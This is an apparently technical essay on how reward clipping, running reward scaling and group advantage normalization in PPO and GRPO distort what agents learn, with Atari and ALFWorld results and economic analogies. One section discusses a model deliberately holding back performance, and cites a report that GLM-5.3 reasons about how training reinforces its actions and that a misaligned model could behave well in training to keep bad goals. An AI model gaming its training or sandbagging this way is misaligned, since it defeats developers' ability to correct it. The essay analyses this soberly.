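| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
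| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100, the median change was 0.4 points, but a few large gains raised the mean change to 34. In Pong, where no reward is larger than 1, Pop-Art and clipping scored almost the same.

Pop-Art's losses to clipping have more than one cause. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents disregard rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. The raw reward was closer to the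 real goal, but with such a short horizon the agent did better with the clipped reward.

Star Gunner looks like a different case, because the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play there, as it also did in Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. Van Hasselt and colleagues don't explain these results, but training an agent on the score itself is unlikely to teach it to play worse than at random, so it most likely failed to learn. The comparison also removed the clipping of both rewards and errors, so some of the differences could come from no longer clipping the errors.

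A common scale matters even more when one network learns every game, because the games with the largest scores can dominate its training. Van Hasselt and Hessel describe a single agent trained on all 57 games. Its median score was above the human median when it used Pop-Art, whether or not rewards were clipped. Without Pop-Art, it did much worse on clipped rewards and learned almost nothing from raw ones.

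### Compressing the predicted return

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, illustrate the harm from clipping with a one-throw version of Bowling. Once the reward is clipped, knocking down one pin is as good as knocking down ten, so any throw that hits something is optimal. Their solution is to leave the reward alone and have the network predict a compressed version of the return:

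h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

To compute a target, the algorithm converts the network's prediction for the next situation back into points, discounts it, adds the raw reward and compresses the sum. A return of 3,000 becomes 84 and a return of 50 becomes 6.6, so the numbers are much closer together but in the same order.

The algorithm compresses the total rather than each reward, so an agent gains nothing by splitting a payoff. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if nothing in the game is random. Randomness can change the best policy, as it can when a designer takes the square root of each reward. In the earlier choice between a sure 2 and a 30 percent chance of 10, the sure reward becomes 0.752 and the gamble averages 0.725, so the best policy takes the sure reward.

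They also prove that learning settles on a single set of predictions in games with random outcomes, provided the discount factor is low enough. For this h, the proof requires a discount factor below about 0.02. They used 0.999, so they had to rely on experiments.

Pohlen and colleagues' full agent beat the average human in 40 of 42 games, but it also learned from recordings of an expert player, so it is hard to tell how much the compression contributed. The best evidence is a test on six games, where the agent did significantly worse when trained on raw returns without the compression. Replacing the compression with Pop-Art also made the agent worse. Pohlen and colleagues suspect that the expert's recordings exposed the network to very large rewards before Pop-Art's statistics had adjusted. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the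 same compression to A3C, a method that trains a policy and a critic together.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a stronger compression in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practices inside it:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 3,000 into 8.0 and 50 into 3.9. Training a network to predict the symlog of a random reward would cause the same problem as h. For the 30 percent chance of 10 points, the average symlog would be 0.3 × ln 11 = 0.72, which converts back to 1.05 points instead of the actual average of 3.

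DreamerV3 avoids this for rewards and returns by predicting probabilities. Its critic assigns a probability to each of a set of possible returns, which are close together near zero and farther apart as they extend to almost 500 million. If a target falls between two of these values, training divides the weight between them, giving more to the closer one. The prediction is the average in points, so a 70 percent probability of 0 and a 30 percent probability of 10 correctly give 3. The size of the update depends on the probabilities, not the number of points, so the same settings work for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

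DreamerV3 scored 408,961 in Star Gunner and 314,947 in Time Pilot, two of the games in which Pop-Art had done worse than clipping. These scores show that agents can learn to play both games very well without clipping. They don't measure the effect of DreamerV3's critic, because DreamerV3 differs from Double DQN in many other ways, including a longer horizon.

### PPO with and without clipping

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested whether DreamerV3's methods would also help PPO. They trained it on all 57 games, where the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Without clipping, standard PPO did much worse. Adding DreamerV3's methods recovered most of the loss, chiefly because of symlog, but PPO with simple clipping still did slightly better. With clipping,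 the full set of methods made little difference, and symlog alone made PPO somewhat worse.

PPO already normalized its advantages in these experiments, but that evidently wasn't enough. This is likely in part because normalizing advantages rescales the policy's updates, while the critic must still predict returns of any size. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) had dropped reward clipping because later normalization might make it unnecessary, but did not compare the two.

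Another option is to normalize the rewards themselves. Hafner and colleagues did this for the PPO agent they compared with DreamerV3, clipping only rewards beyond 10 standard deviations. Symlog recovered most of the performance PPO lost without clipping, so clipping seems to help PPO mostly by keeping the numbers small, which other methods can also do.

Sullivan and colleagues also restricted the returns that PPO's critic could predict in Breakout. Even a limit of 1 reduced the score only slightly. Such a limit is probably less harmful in PPO than in C51, because PPO uses the predictions to evaluate actions it has already taken, while C51 uses them to choose actions.

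### What current agents do

Clipping to the sign is still common in 2026. *ANO* applies it to the training rewards and records raw scores for evaluation. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) does the same and adds a bonus scaled to the average size of the clipped rewards. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) leaves the game's rewards unclipped but stores only their signs for training, which has the same effect on the learner.

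Other agents avoid reward clipping. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), which studies agents that learn from each experience as it arrives, normalizes the rewards instead. DreamerV3 remains a standard point of comparison, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses it as a representative agent of its type.

Researchers comparing two algorithms have a reason to keep the older practice of clipping rewards, since changing the reward as well would make the results harder to interpret. That isn't a reason to clip rewards by default in a new task. Clipping worked in Atari partly because an agent that scores often usually gets a high score, and a designer can't assume the same of a task in a warehouse or a factory.

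### When clipping distorts play

Clipping is harmless if all nonzero rewards, both gains and losses, have the same size, because it then only rescales them. But if a win gives a reward of 10 and a loss gives −1, clipping turns them into 1 and −1. An agent that wins a third of its games and loses the rest would then get more reward by not playing, even though it would gain an average of 2.7 per game without clipping.

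Clipping rewards of different sizes may also be harmless if the same behavior collects both the large and the small ones. It becomes risky when the agent has to give up several small rewards to get a large one, as in a ghost chase, or accept several small losses to avoid a large one.

A developer can look for this by recording the clipped return alongside the raw score. Consider two ways of playing Ms. Pac-Man, with no discounting:

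| | Pellets | Ghosts | Raw score | Clipped return | Points per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting ghosts | 100 | 4 | 4,000 | 104 | 38 |
| Eating pellets | 120 | 0 | 1,200 | 120 | 10 |

Training on clipped rewards would push an agent from the first way of playing to the second. The clipped return would rise by 15 percent while the score fell by 70 percent. A developer who looked only at the clipped return would think training was going well.

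If the score stops rising, the cause is less clear, and training a second agent on raw rewards can help identify it. If the second agent scores more points from fewer rewards, clipping was probably distorting the first agent's play. If the second agent collects fewer points and fewer rewards, it may have learned badly. An agent like the one in Time Pilot could earn a higher discounted return in points and still have a lower final score, which would suggest that its discount factor is too low.

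The comparison has to be made game by game. Pop-Art's median change was 0.4 points, but the changes included a ninefold gain in Centipede and a collapse in Star Gunner. Even the ranking of two agents can depend on how their scores are summarized. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the order of the older agents Rainbow and IQN reverses when scores are averaged over all of training instead of the last tenth.

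## Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their scale

The Atari programs clipped every reward to the same range throughout training. PPO programs for simulated robots usually keep a running estimate of the scale of the rewards, divide each reward by it, and then clip the result. Division alone doesn't change the relative value of different rewards. But clipping after the division caps rewards at a level that moves with the estimate, so the best behavior under the clipped reward can change while the task stays the same.

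### How PPO scales rewards

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, set out the steps in OpenAI's standard PPO code:

1. Start a running sum R at 0.
2. After each reward r, replace R with γR + r.
3. Add the new R to a running record of the mean and standard deviation of all its values so far.
4. Divide r by that standard deviation, S, without subtracting the mean.
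5. Clip the result, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10.

Suppose the first three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The running sum is then 1, 0.9 and 2.81. These values have a standard deviation of 0.88, so the third reward becomes 2/0.88 = 2.3.

The spread of the running sum is a better measure of scale than the spread of single rewards because the critic predicts returns, and their size depends on how often rewards come. If rewards are independent from one step to the next and have a standard deviation of σ, the running sum has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²), or about 7σ when γ is 0.99. A limit of 10 on the scaled rewards then affects only rewards larger than about 70σ, so it may never take effect in a task with frequent rewards of similar size.

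The clip matters more when rewards are rare. If an agent earns nothing for 9,999 steps and then gets its first reward, the standard deviation is about a hundredth of that reward. The scaled reward is therefore about 100, whatever its original size. The clip cuts it to 10, which protects the network from one very large update.

### Evidence that scaling helps

Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the extra steps in the PPO code on two simulated robots, a humanoid and a two-legged walker. The steps were reward scaling, a limit on changes in the critic's predictions, a particular choice of initial network weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. For each of the 16 combinations of steps switched on or off, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents per robot. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, those initial weights and the falling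 learning rate. The researchers lacked the computing power to test the reward clip in the same way.

They also compared the full PPO code with a version that left out all nine extra steps, including the clip. The full code scored about 20 percent higher on the humanoid and the walker, and 17 percent higher on a one-legged hopper. These gains combine the effects of all nine steps, so they don't show how much the scaling or the clip contributed.

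Little evidence supports clipping at 5 or 10 in particular. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good settings for a PPO variant without the usual limit on policy change, and ended up with reward limits of 2.5 for the hopper, 10 for the humanoid and 30 for the walker. The search varied other settings at the same time, so this is weak evidence about the reward limits themselves.

Sullivan and colleagues later ran PPO experiments on simulated control tasks as well as Atari games, but they tested DreamerV3's methods as additions to PPO, so these 2020 results are still the more direct evidence on reward scaling.

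### Division alone caps nothing

Dividing rewards by a fixed positive S doesn't change which policy is best. It also puts no ceiling on rewards. If S is 5, a reward of 50 becomes 10 and a reward of 5,000 becomes 1,000. The procedure doesn't subtract the mean, so it avoids the problems that a constant shift can cause.

Learning can also remain stable when the scale of rewards changes during training. In one test in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, every reward grew to five times its original size over 4,000 rounds. Ordinary learners that standardized their returns in each round were unaffected.

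### A jackpot whose price changes

Adding the clip makes the size of the divisor important. Suppose an agent earns 1 for an ordinary event, which happens about once every 50 steps. With γ at 0.99, the spread S is about 1. The agent then learns to find a jackpot of 50 about once every 5,000 steps, and the spread rises to about 5. With a limit of 10, the effective rewards are:

| | Spread of 1 | Spread of 5 |
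|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event (raw reward 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Jackpot (raw reward 50) | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary events worth as much as one jackpot | 10 | 50 |
| Largest raw reward that escapes the clip | 10 | 50 |

The relative price of the jackpot rises from 10 to 50 ordinary events, although the game itself hasn't changed. The reason is that clipping after division is the same as clipping first, at a limit that depends on the spread, and then dividing:

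clip(r/S, −c, c) = clip(r, −cS, cS) / S

In raw points, the cap is c × S. A spread of 5 raises it to 50, just enough to restore the jackpot's true value relative to an ordinary event. If the spread rises further, the jackpot's value stays at 50.

The moving cap can trap an agent in the worse of two strategies. Suppose it can either collect an ordinary event every 50 steps or search for jackpots and find one every 1,000 steps. The jackpots bring 0.05 raw points per step and the ordinary events 0.02. At a spread of 1, however, clipping reduces the jackpots to 0.01 per step, so training favors the ordinary events. An agent that collects only ordinary events keeps the spread near 1, so training continues to favor them. If the agent searches only for jackpots, the spread is about 11 and the cap is far above a jackpot's 50 points, so training favors the jackpots. The two strategies earn equal clipped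 rewards at a spread of 2. Which one the agent learns can therefore depend on how it behaves at the start, as with clipped advantages.

The relative weight of large penalties changes in the same way. With the same limit, a robot crash with a penalty of 50 counts as much as 10 scrapes with a penalty of 1 each when the spread is 1, and as much as 50 scrapes when the spread is 5. A developer who wants the robot to avoid crashes from the start would have to raise the limit.

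### The ratchet effect

Employers also change the terms of pay in response to results. The contact-lens salespeople had reason to worry that a good quarter would raise their quota. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how much this weakens an incentive. In the simplest version, a worker earns a bonus of b for each unit above a target, and the next period's target rises by a fraction λ of that excess.

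One extra unit earns b now, but it raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the worker discounts future income at an interest rate i per period, the extra unit is worth only

b × i / (i + λ)

With an interest rate of 10 percent and λ at 0.3, a $100 bonus is worth $25. A worker who finds the extra unit costs $40 in effort will not produce it, but would if the target were fixed. With no discounting, the worker would eventually lose the entire bonus to higher targets.

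*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment on this problem. Participants playing workers held back substantially when no one competed for their labor or their jobs. Competition between either firms or workers almost eliminated the effect. A model in training has no such protection because it can't change employers.

Reward scaling is closer to a cut in the piece rate than to a higher target. If an agent doubles all its rewards, their spread eventually doubles too, and the scaled rewards return to their old size. A worker who dislikes effort would object to doing twice as much for the same pay. In training, the closest equivalent to this dislike of effort is a penalty that isn't scaled, such as a KL penalty with a fixed weight. When the spread rises from 1 to 5, that penalty becomes five times as large relative to the rewards, which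 can pull the policy back toward the reference model.

### Why an ordinary learner does not hold back

An ordinary learner doesn't anticipate that doing well will raise the divisor. Let G be the expected raw return of a policy and S the spread that the policy will eventually produce. A learner that took the ratchet into account would try to raise G/S, whose gradient is

∇(G/S) = ∇G/S − G∇S/S²

The second term is the incentive to hold back, since it favors policies that keep the spread low. PPO omits this term because it calculates S from past rewards and then treats it as a constant. Apart from any clipping, its update follows only ∇G/S.

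Suppose a change in behavior would raise the return from 10 to 12 and the spread from 2 to 3. Once the running estimate of the spread catches up, the scaled return falls from 5 to 4. But the learner compares both behaviors using the same divisor. Dividing by 2 gives 5 and 6, and dividing by 3 gives 3.3 and 4, so training favors the change either way.

A developer could still introduce the ratchet by accident by using scaled returns to choose between two finished training runs. The developer would pick the run with a scaled return of 5 over the one with 4, even though the second earns more reward in the actual task. Comparing raw returns avoids this.

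A small exception occurs within an episode, because the standard procedure updates the spread after every step. An early jackpot therefore slightly reduces the scaled value of later rewards in the same episode, and the learner takes those rewards into account. A single jackpot of 50 would raise a spread of 1 by about 6 percent if it came after a million steps, and by about 0.6 percent if it came after ten million. Updating the statistics only between batches removes the effect.

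### What would have to change

To hold back deliberately, a model would need to know that its rewards affect the number that later rewards are divided by, and to care about rewards beyond the current episode. Some models have begun to reason about the effects of training. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organization Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions might shape future models. They noticed this while reading transcripts of standard evaluations. In some cases, the model reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later.

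Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and related habits during reinforcement learning. The model appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same kind of reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals.

The reasoning they describe is about which behavior training will reinforce. Holding back to keep rewards valuable would take a more specific plan, and there is no evidence that GLM-5.3 has one. The model would have to know or guess how the developers scale its rewards, then keep its performance down long enough to affect the average. Training would also work against the plan, because with the same divisor, an episode in which the model held back would receive a smaller reward than one in which it didn't. The policy update would make holding back less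 likely unless the model did it almost every time, leaving few better episodes for comparison.

### Freezing the statistics

The simplest way to stop the price from moving is to measure the scale once and keep it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, did this when training a model to answer medical questions. Its reward combined several scores, including yes-or-no checks of a rule and reward-model outputs with a much wider range. Before starting GRPO, they sampled many answers from the initial model and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each score. Throughout training they used the same values to compute

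clip((score − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

with δ set to 5, for example. Subtracting the mean is harmless here because a constant shift doesn't affect GRPO's advantages.

Xu and colleagues froze the mean and standard deviation because the model changes quickly early in training, so running estimates would fluctuate and make the reward fluctuate too. Their ablation study removes parts of a separate scheme for weighting the scores, so it doesn't measure how much freezing helped.

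Their experiments show what can go wrong when the weights on different scores respond to performance. One version kept adjusting the weights so that every score contributed equally to the total. Formatting was easy to learn, so its score rose quickly and the program cut its weight. The model's formatting then got worse, the program raised the weight again, and the cycle repeated. Another version gave more weight to scores that were below target or looked risky, and less to scores that overlapped. On 100 hard questions, doctors found 9 severe errors with this version and 21 with equal contributions. Both versions changed the weights during training, so the rule for changing them evidently matters.

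Freezing the estimate also preserves any error in the initial measurement. If the starting agent in the jackpot example never finds a jackpot, its spread is 1, and a limit of 10 will reward jackpots too little throughout training. The developer would need to set the limit to at least 50 or include some jackpots in the reference sample. A high limit also leaves room for a model to improve. If the initial scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a limit of 5 standard deviations gives no extra reward to answers scoring above 4.5.

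### Slower averages

A slower average makes a jackpot's value relative to ordinary events change more gradually, but it takes longer to correct the scale. Suppose the agent spends a million steps with a spread of 1, then starts finding jackpots often enough to raise the spread to 5. If the program weights all past steps equally, after another million steps the estimate will be only about 3.6, and a jackpot will be worth 36 ordinary events.

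An average over roughly the last 10,000 steps would catch up much sooner, but a single jackpot would raise the estimate from 1 to about 3.7. The next jackpot would then be worth 37 ordinary events instead of 10, and this number would gradually fall back if no more jackpots came. DreamerV3 makes its estimate of scale less sensitive to extremes by using a slowly changing average of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns.

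A developer who only wants to keep the relative values of rewards fixed can raise the limit until it no longer cuts rewards that should count in full. Logging c × S next to the largest raw reward shows when the clip takes effect. With a higher limit, rare rewards may cause larger updates, which the clip was meant to prevent.

### Estimates from a Kalman filter

Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts over time and that each measurement shows only imperfectly. They object that a plain running average never forgets old data, so it can lag behind as the policy improves. Their filter keeps an estimate x of the average return and a variance P that measures its uncertainty about x. Each new return G leads to three calculations:

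1. Add the expected drift Q to the uncertainty: P′ = P + Q.
2. Compute how far to trust the new return: K = P′/(P′ + N), where N is the variance of the noise in a single return.
3. Update both values: x ← x + K(G − x) and P ← (1 − K)P′.

The program then uses (G − x)/√P in the policy update, adding a tiny constant to P to prevent division by zero. The estimate x moves quickly toward new returns when it is uncertain, because K is large, and slowly when returns are noisy, because K is small.

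The divisor behaves differently from PPO's, because √P measures uncertainty about the average and not the spread of the returns. With Q and N fixed, P settles at

P = (√(Q² + 4QN) − Q) / 2

If Q is 0.01 and N is 1, the divisor settles at about 0.31, whether typical returns are 5 or 5,000. The relative weights of rewards would therefore stay fixed even with a clip, but the filter would not bring tasks with very different rewards to a common scale. Xia and Li also tried updating N from recent errors. When Q is small compared with N, the divisor in this version grows roughly with the square root of the spread. Adding a clip to this version would make the relative weights change again.

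With the filter, PPO learned CartPole, a simple balancing task, in 77 episodes instead of 306, and learned to land a simulated spacecraft in 750 instead of 991. The baseline standardized returns with a running mean and standard deviation, so these results don't show whether the filter would beat PPO's usual division. Xia and Li also tuned Q and N for each task. In CartPole, changing Q alone moved the result between 69 and 170 episodes, still fewer than without the filter. The method looks promising on these two small tasks, but a developer would have to tune Q and N for a new one.

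## Normalizing advantages within a batch or group

Advantage normalization computes its divisor from the current batch or, in GRPO, from a handful of responses to the same prompt, whereas PPO's reward scaling estimates its divisor from the whole history of training. The divisor is smallest when those responses earn nearly equal rewards, so a trivial difference in reward can change the policy as much as a large one. Even a strict limit on the size of a reward may therefore do little to reduce its effect on the policy.

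### How standardizing hides the size of a difference

Suppose three responses to a prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.41, so their advantages are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If three responses to another prompt score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.041 and the advantages are the same. The differences in the first group might be between a correct answer and a useless one, while those in the second might be noise in the grader.

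Unless all the rewards are equal, the squares of the n advantages always add up to n. This limits how large a single advantage can be. If one response has an advantage of z, the others must add up to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Therefore

z² + z²/(n − 1) ≤ n

which means that z is at most √(n − 1). Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the standard deviation, which lowers the limit to (n − 1)/√n. In a group of four, the two limits are 1.73 and 1.5. A response that scores 10 while the other three score 0 reaches the limit, but so does a response that scores 0.01 while the other three score 0.

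### Pay by rank

With only two responses, the better one gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. Economists call a pay scheme like this a tournament. In the classic model, from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), two workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂. If they are evenly matched, an extra unit of output is worth

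(W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

to each of them, where g is the probability density of the difference in their luck. The incentive depends on the gap between the prizes, so the employer can strengthen it by widening the gap. With risk-neutral workers, the right gap produces the same effort as the best piece rate.

A tournament also protects workers from shared bad luck, because a recession that lowers everyone's sales equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting the group mean similarly removes the effect of a hard prompt that lowers every response's reward equally. But an employer can choose prizes to suit the importance of the work, whereas standardizing a group of two responses with different rewards always puts their advantages 2 apart.

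A response gets no extra credit for winning by a wide margin, which can change the best choice between gambles. Suppose a group of two contains one of each option from the earlier choice between a sure reward of 2 and a 30 percent chance of 10. The gamble comes out ahead only 30 percent of the time, so its average advantage is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and training favors the sure reward. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gamble's average advantage would be 0.5. In a large group, the standard deviation hardly depends on any one response, so training favors the gamble even with the division. Relative pay made people take more risk in the bank experiments, but a contest can also encourage caution when the safer option comes out ahead more often.

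### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many reasoning tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the average update without the division follows ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, GRPO therefore follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

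The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the weight GRPO gives to a small improvement in the success rate. This weight is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, so going from 1 to 2 percent correct counts several times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent. Questions the model almost always gets right receive the same extra weight as those it almost always gets wrong.

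Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and work out what happens in groups of ordinary size. If k of G responses are correct, the update for that question is exactly

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of log π for the correct and the incorrect responses. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. It is largest when the responses split evenly, and zero when they are all right or all wrong.

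Averaging this formula over the possible values of k gives the actual weight on an improvement, which is much flatter in a small group:

| Success rate | Weight in a very large group | Weight in a group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

At a success rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update. The weight cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. This equals the limit on a single advantage, because at very low success rates nearly every group that produces an update has exactly one correct answer.

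Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using a language model's solve rates on 215,608 math problems, with 64 attempts at each. With very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time would make up 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 percent.

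In the simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions after 150 rounds was 99 percent when advantages were divided by the standard deviation and 88 percent when they weren't. Part of this difference may come from larger updates, since the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. Each simulated question also had its own parameter, so practice on one couldn't affect another, whereas in a language model it can.

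Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the reward's weight relative to a KL penalty in the training loss. When one answer in a group of 64 is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.12, so the division makes that weight about eight times larger.

### A bonus that could not exceed 0.1

These results assume that correctness is the only source of reward. Developers often add small terms for format, length or progress, and the division can make them very large.

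Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used GRPO to train language models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model earned 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a bonus for accurate predictions. At each step the model predicted a few facts about its next observation, such as its location, and a program gave the prediction an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus at step t was

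0.1 × (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, leaving 0.1 × (Φ_T − Φ₀), so the bonuses total at most 0.1, or 1 percent of the reward for completing the task.

The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but Φ measures the policy's own predictions and doesn't depend on the state alone, so the proof that shaping preserves the best behavior doesn't apply. Still, a total bonus of 0.1 looks too small to do much harm next to a reward of 10.

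It stops being small when every attempt in a group fails. Let λ be the coefficient on the bonus, here 0.1, and let s_i be the total change in accuracy during attempt i. The only differences between the returns are then λs_i, so the advantages are

A_i = (λs_i − λs̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the s_i. The coefficient λ cancels. If the four values of s_i are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. If one attempt had succeeded, its reward of 10 would have raised the standard deviation to about 4.3. A difference of 0.06 between two bonuses would then have changed the advantages by only about 0.014.

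Limiting a reward therefore does not necessarily limit the incentive it creates. An employer could make the same mistake by counting tidy paperwork as at most $1 of sales, then dividing a fixed weekly bonus pool by employees' relative results. In a week without sales, paperwork alone would determine how the whole pool was divided.

Wang's program amplified the bonus more than this example suggests. It standardized all the steps from the four attempts together, up to 200 steps, which raised the limit on a single advantage from 1.5 to about 14. The bonuses cancelled out over the episode, but this gave no protection because the program standardized the bonuses for individual steps. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached between 5 and 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

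The cancellation is exact only if nothing else varies within the group. Wang's reward also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which could account for some of the spread. But runs with the same penalty and no prediction bonus didn't collapse, so the penalty alone can't explain the collapse.

### The collapse

Wang tried three coefficients with a model of 4 billion parameters:

| Coefficient λ | Largest advantages in groups where all attempts failed | Success rate at the end of training |
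|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

Making the bonus ten times smaller made no difference, but without the bonus the same model finished at 49.5 percent. Wang counts eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division throughout, across three model sizes and three group sizes, and all of them collapsed.

With λ at 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model improved to a success rate of 34 percent after 25 rounds of training, then declined. By round 85, its predictions were perfect, but it was failing every task in the regular tests and using all 50 steps of each episode. Wang replayed a smaller collapsed model and found that it repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a healthy model. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. Staying in one place and repeating an action makes the next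 observation easy to predict.

The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a brain that minimizes surprise, as some theories say it does, wouldn't simply seek out a dark, quiet room. In these runs, as the model succeeded less often, more groups contained only failures, so the bonus determined more of the updates, which lowered the success rate further.

### What prevented it

Wang then changed one part of the training at a time. These are success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model near the end of training:

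| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, with the division | 49.5% |
| Bonus, with the division | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without the division | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without the division | 52.6% |
| Bonus, with the division, skipping groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus standardized separately and then capped at 0.1 | 31.2% |
| Random bonus with the same variance, with the division | 23.4% |

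Removing the division prevented the collapse, although the agent did no better than it would have without the bonus. When Wang removed the division later, from a model that had failed every test for 70 rounds, the model still never completed a task in another 50 rounds of training. By then its predictions were perfect, so the bonus hardly varied, and it had no successes to learn from.

The separately capped bonus performed poorly even though the cap worked as intended. Standardizing stretched small differences in accuracy to a fixed size before the cap applied, so the bonus had almost the same influence however little the attempts differed. In final tests of two such runs, the model completed 28 and 32 percent of its tasks, compared with 43 and 41 percent in the matching runs without the bonus. The random bonus, which the model couldn't learn to control, also did serious damage but didn't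 cause a collapse. A complete collapse therefore seems to require a bonus that the model can learn to earn.

Methods that don't divide by the spread within a group also avoided the collapse. These included PPO with a critic and a method that standardizes over the whole batch. A batch usually contains some successes, which keep the divisor from becoming tiny.

Most of these variants ran only once, on a single family of models and with about a quarter of the usual training budget. Healthy runs of the same method differed by 4 to 17 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The fall to nearly zero is far larger, and it recurred in WebShop, a simulated shopping task. There the success rate was 60 percent without the bonus, 1 percent with it, and 59 percent with the bonus but without the division.

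### When one response affects another's reward

Subtracting the mean is usually harmless. In a group of K responses, subtracting the group's mean reward from a response's reward gives (K − 1)/K times the advantage that subtracting the mean of the other rewards would give. If each reward depends only on its own response, the other rewards are independent of that response, so subtracting their mean doesn't change the average update. Subtracting the whole group's mean therefore only shrinks the average update, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate would offset this.

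Independence fails when the reward depends on the rest of the group. Developers may, for example, reward responses for differing from one another, so that the model doesn't give everyone the same answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the update then favors. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in their group. The average update is proportional to

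E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) ∇log π(y)]

With α = 1, this raises the average reward of the whole group, which is usually what the developer wants. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives α = 0, so training ignores the effect on other responses. Subtracting the group mean gives α = −1/(K − 1), so training favors responses that lower the others' rewards. This rule maximizes each response's reward minus the average of the others. These scores always add up to zero, so one can rise only if another falls.

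Lazear pointed out in 1989 that workers in a tournament have a similar reason to sabotage one another. A model generates each sampled response without seeing the others, so it can't plan sabotage. Training can still make a response more likely because that response tends to lower the others' rewards.

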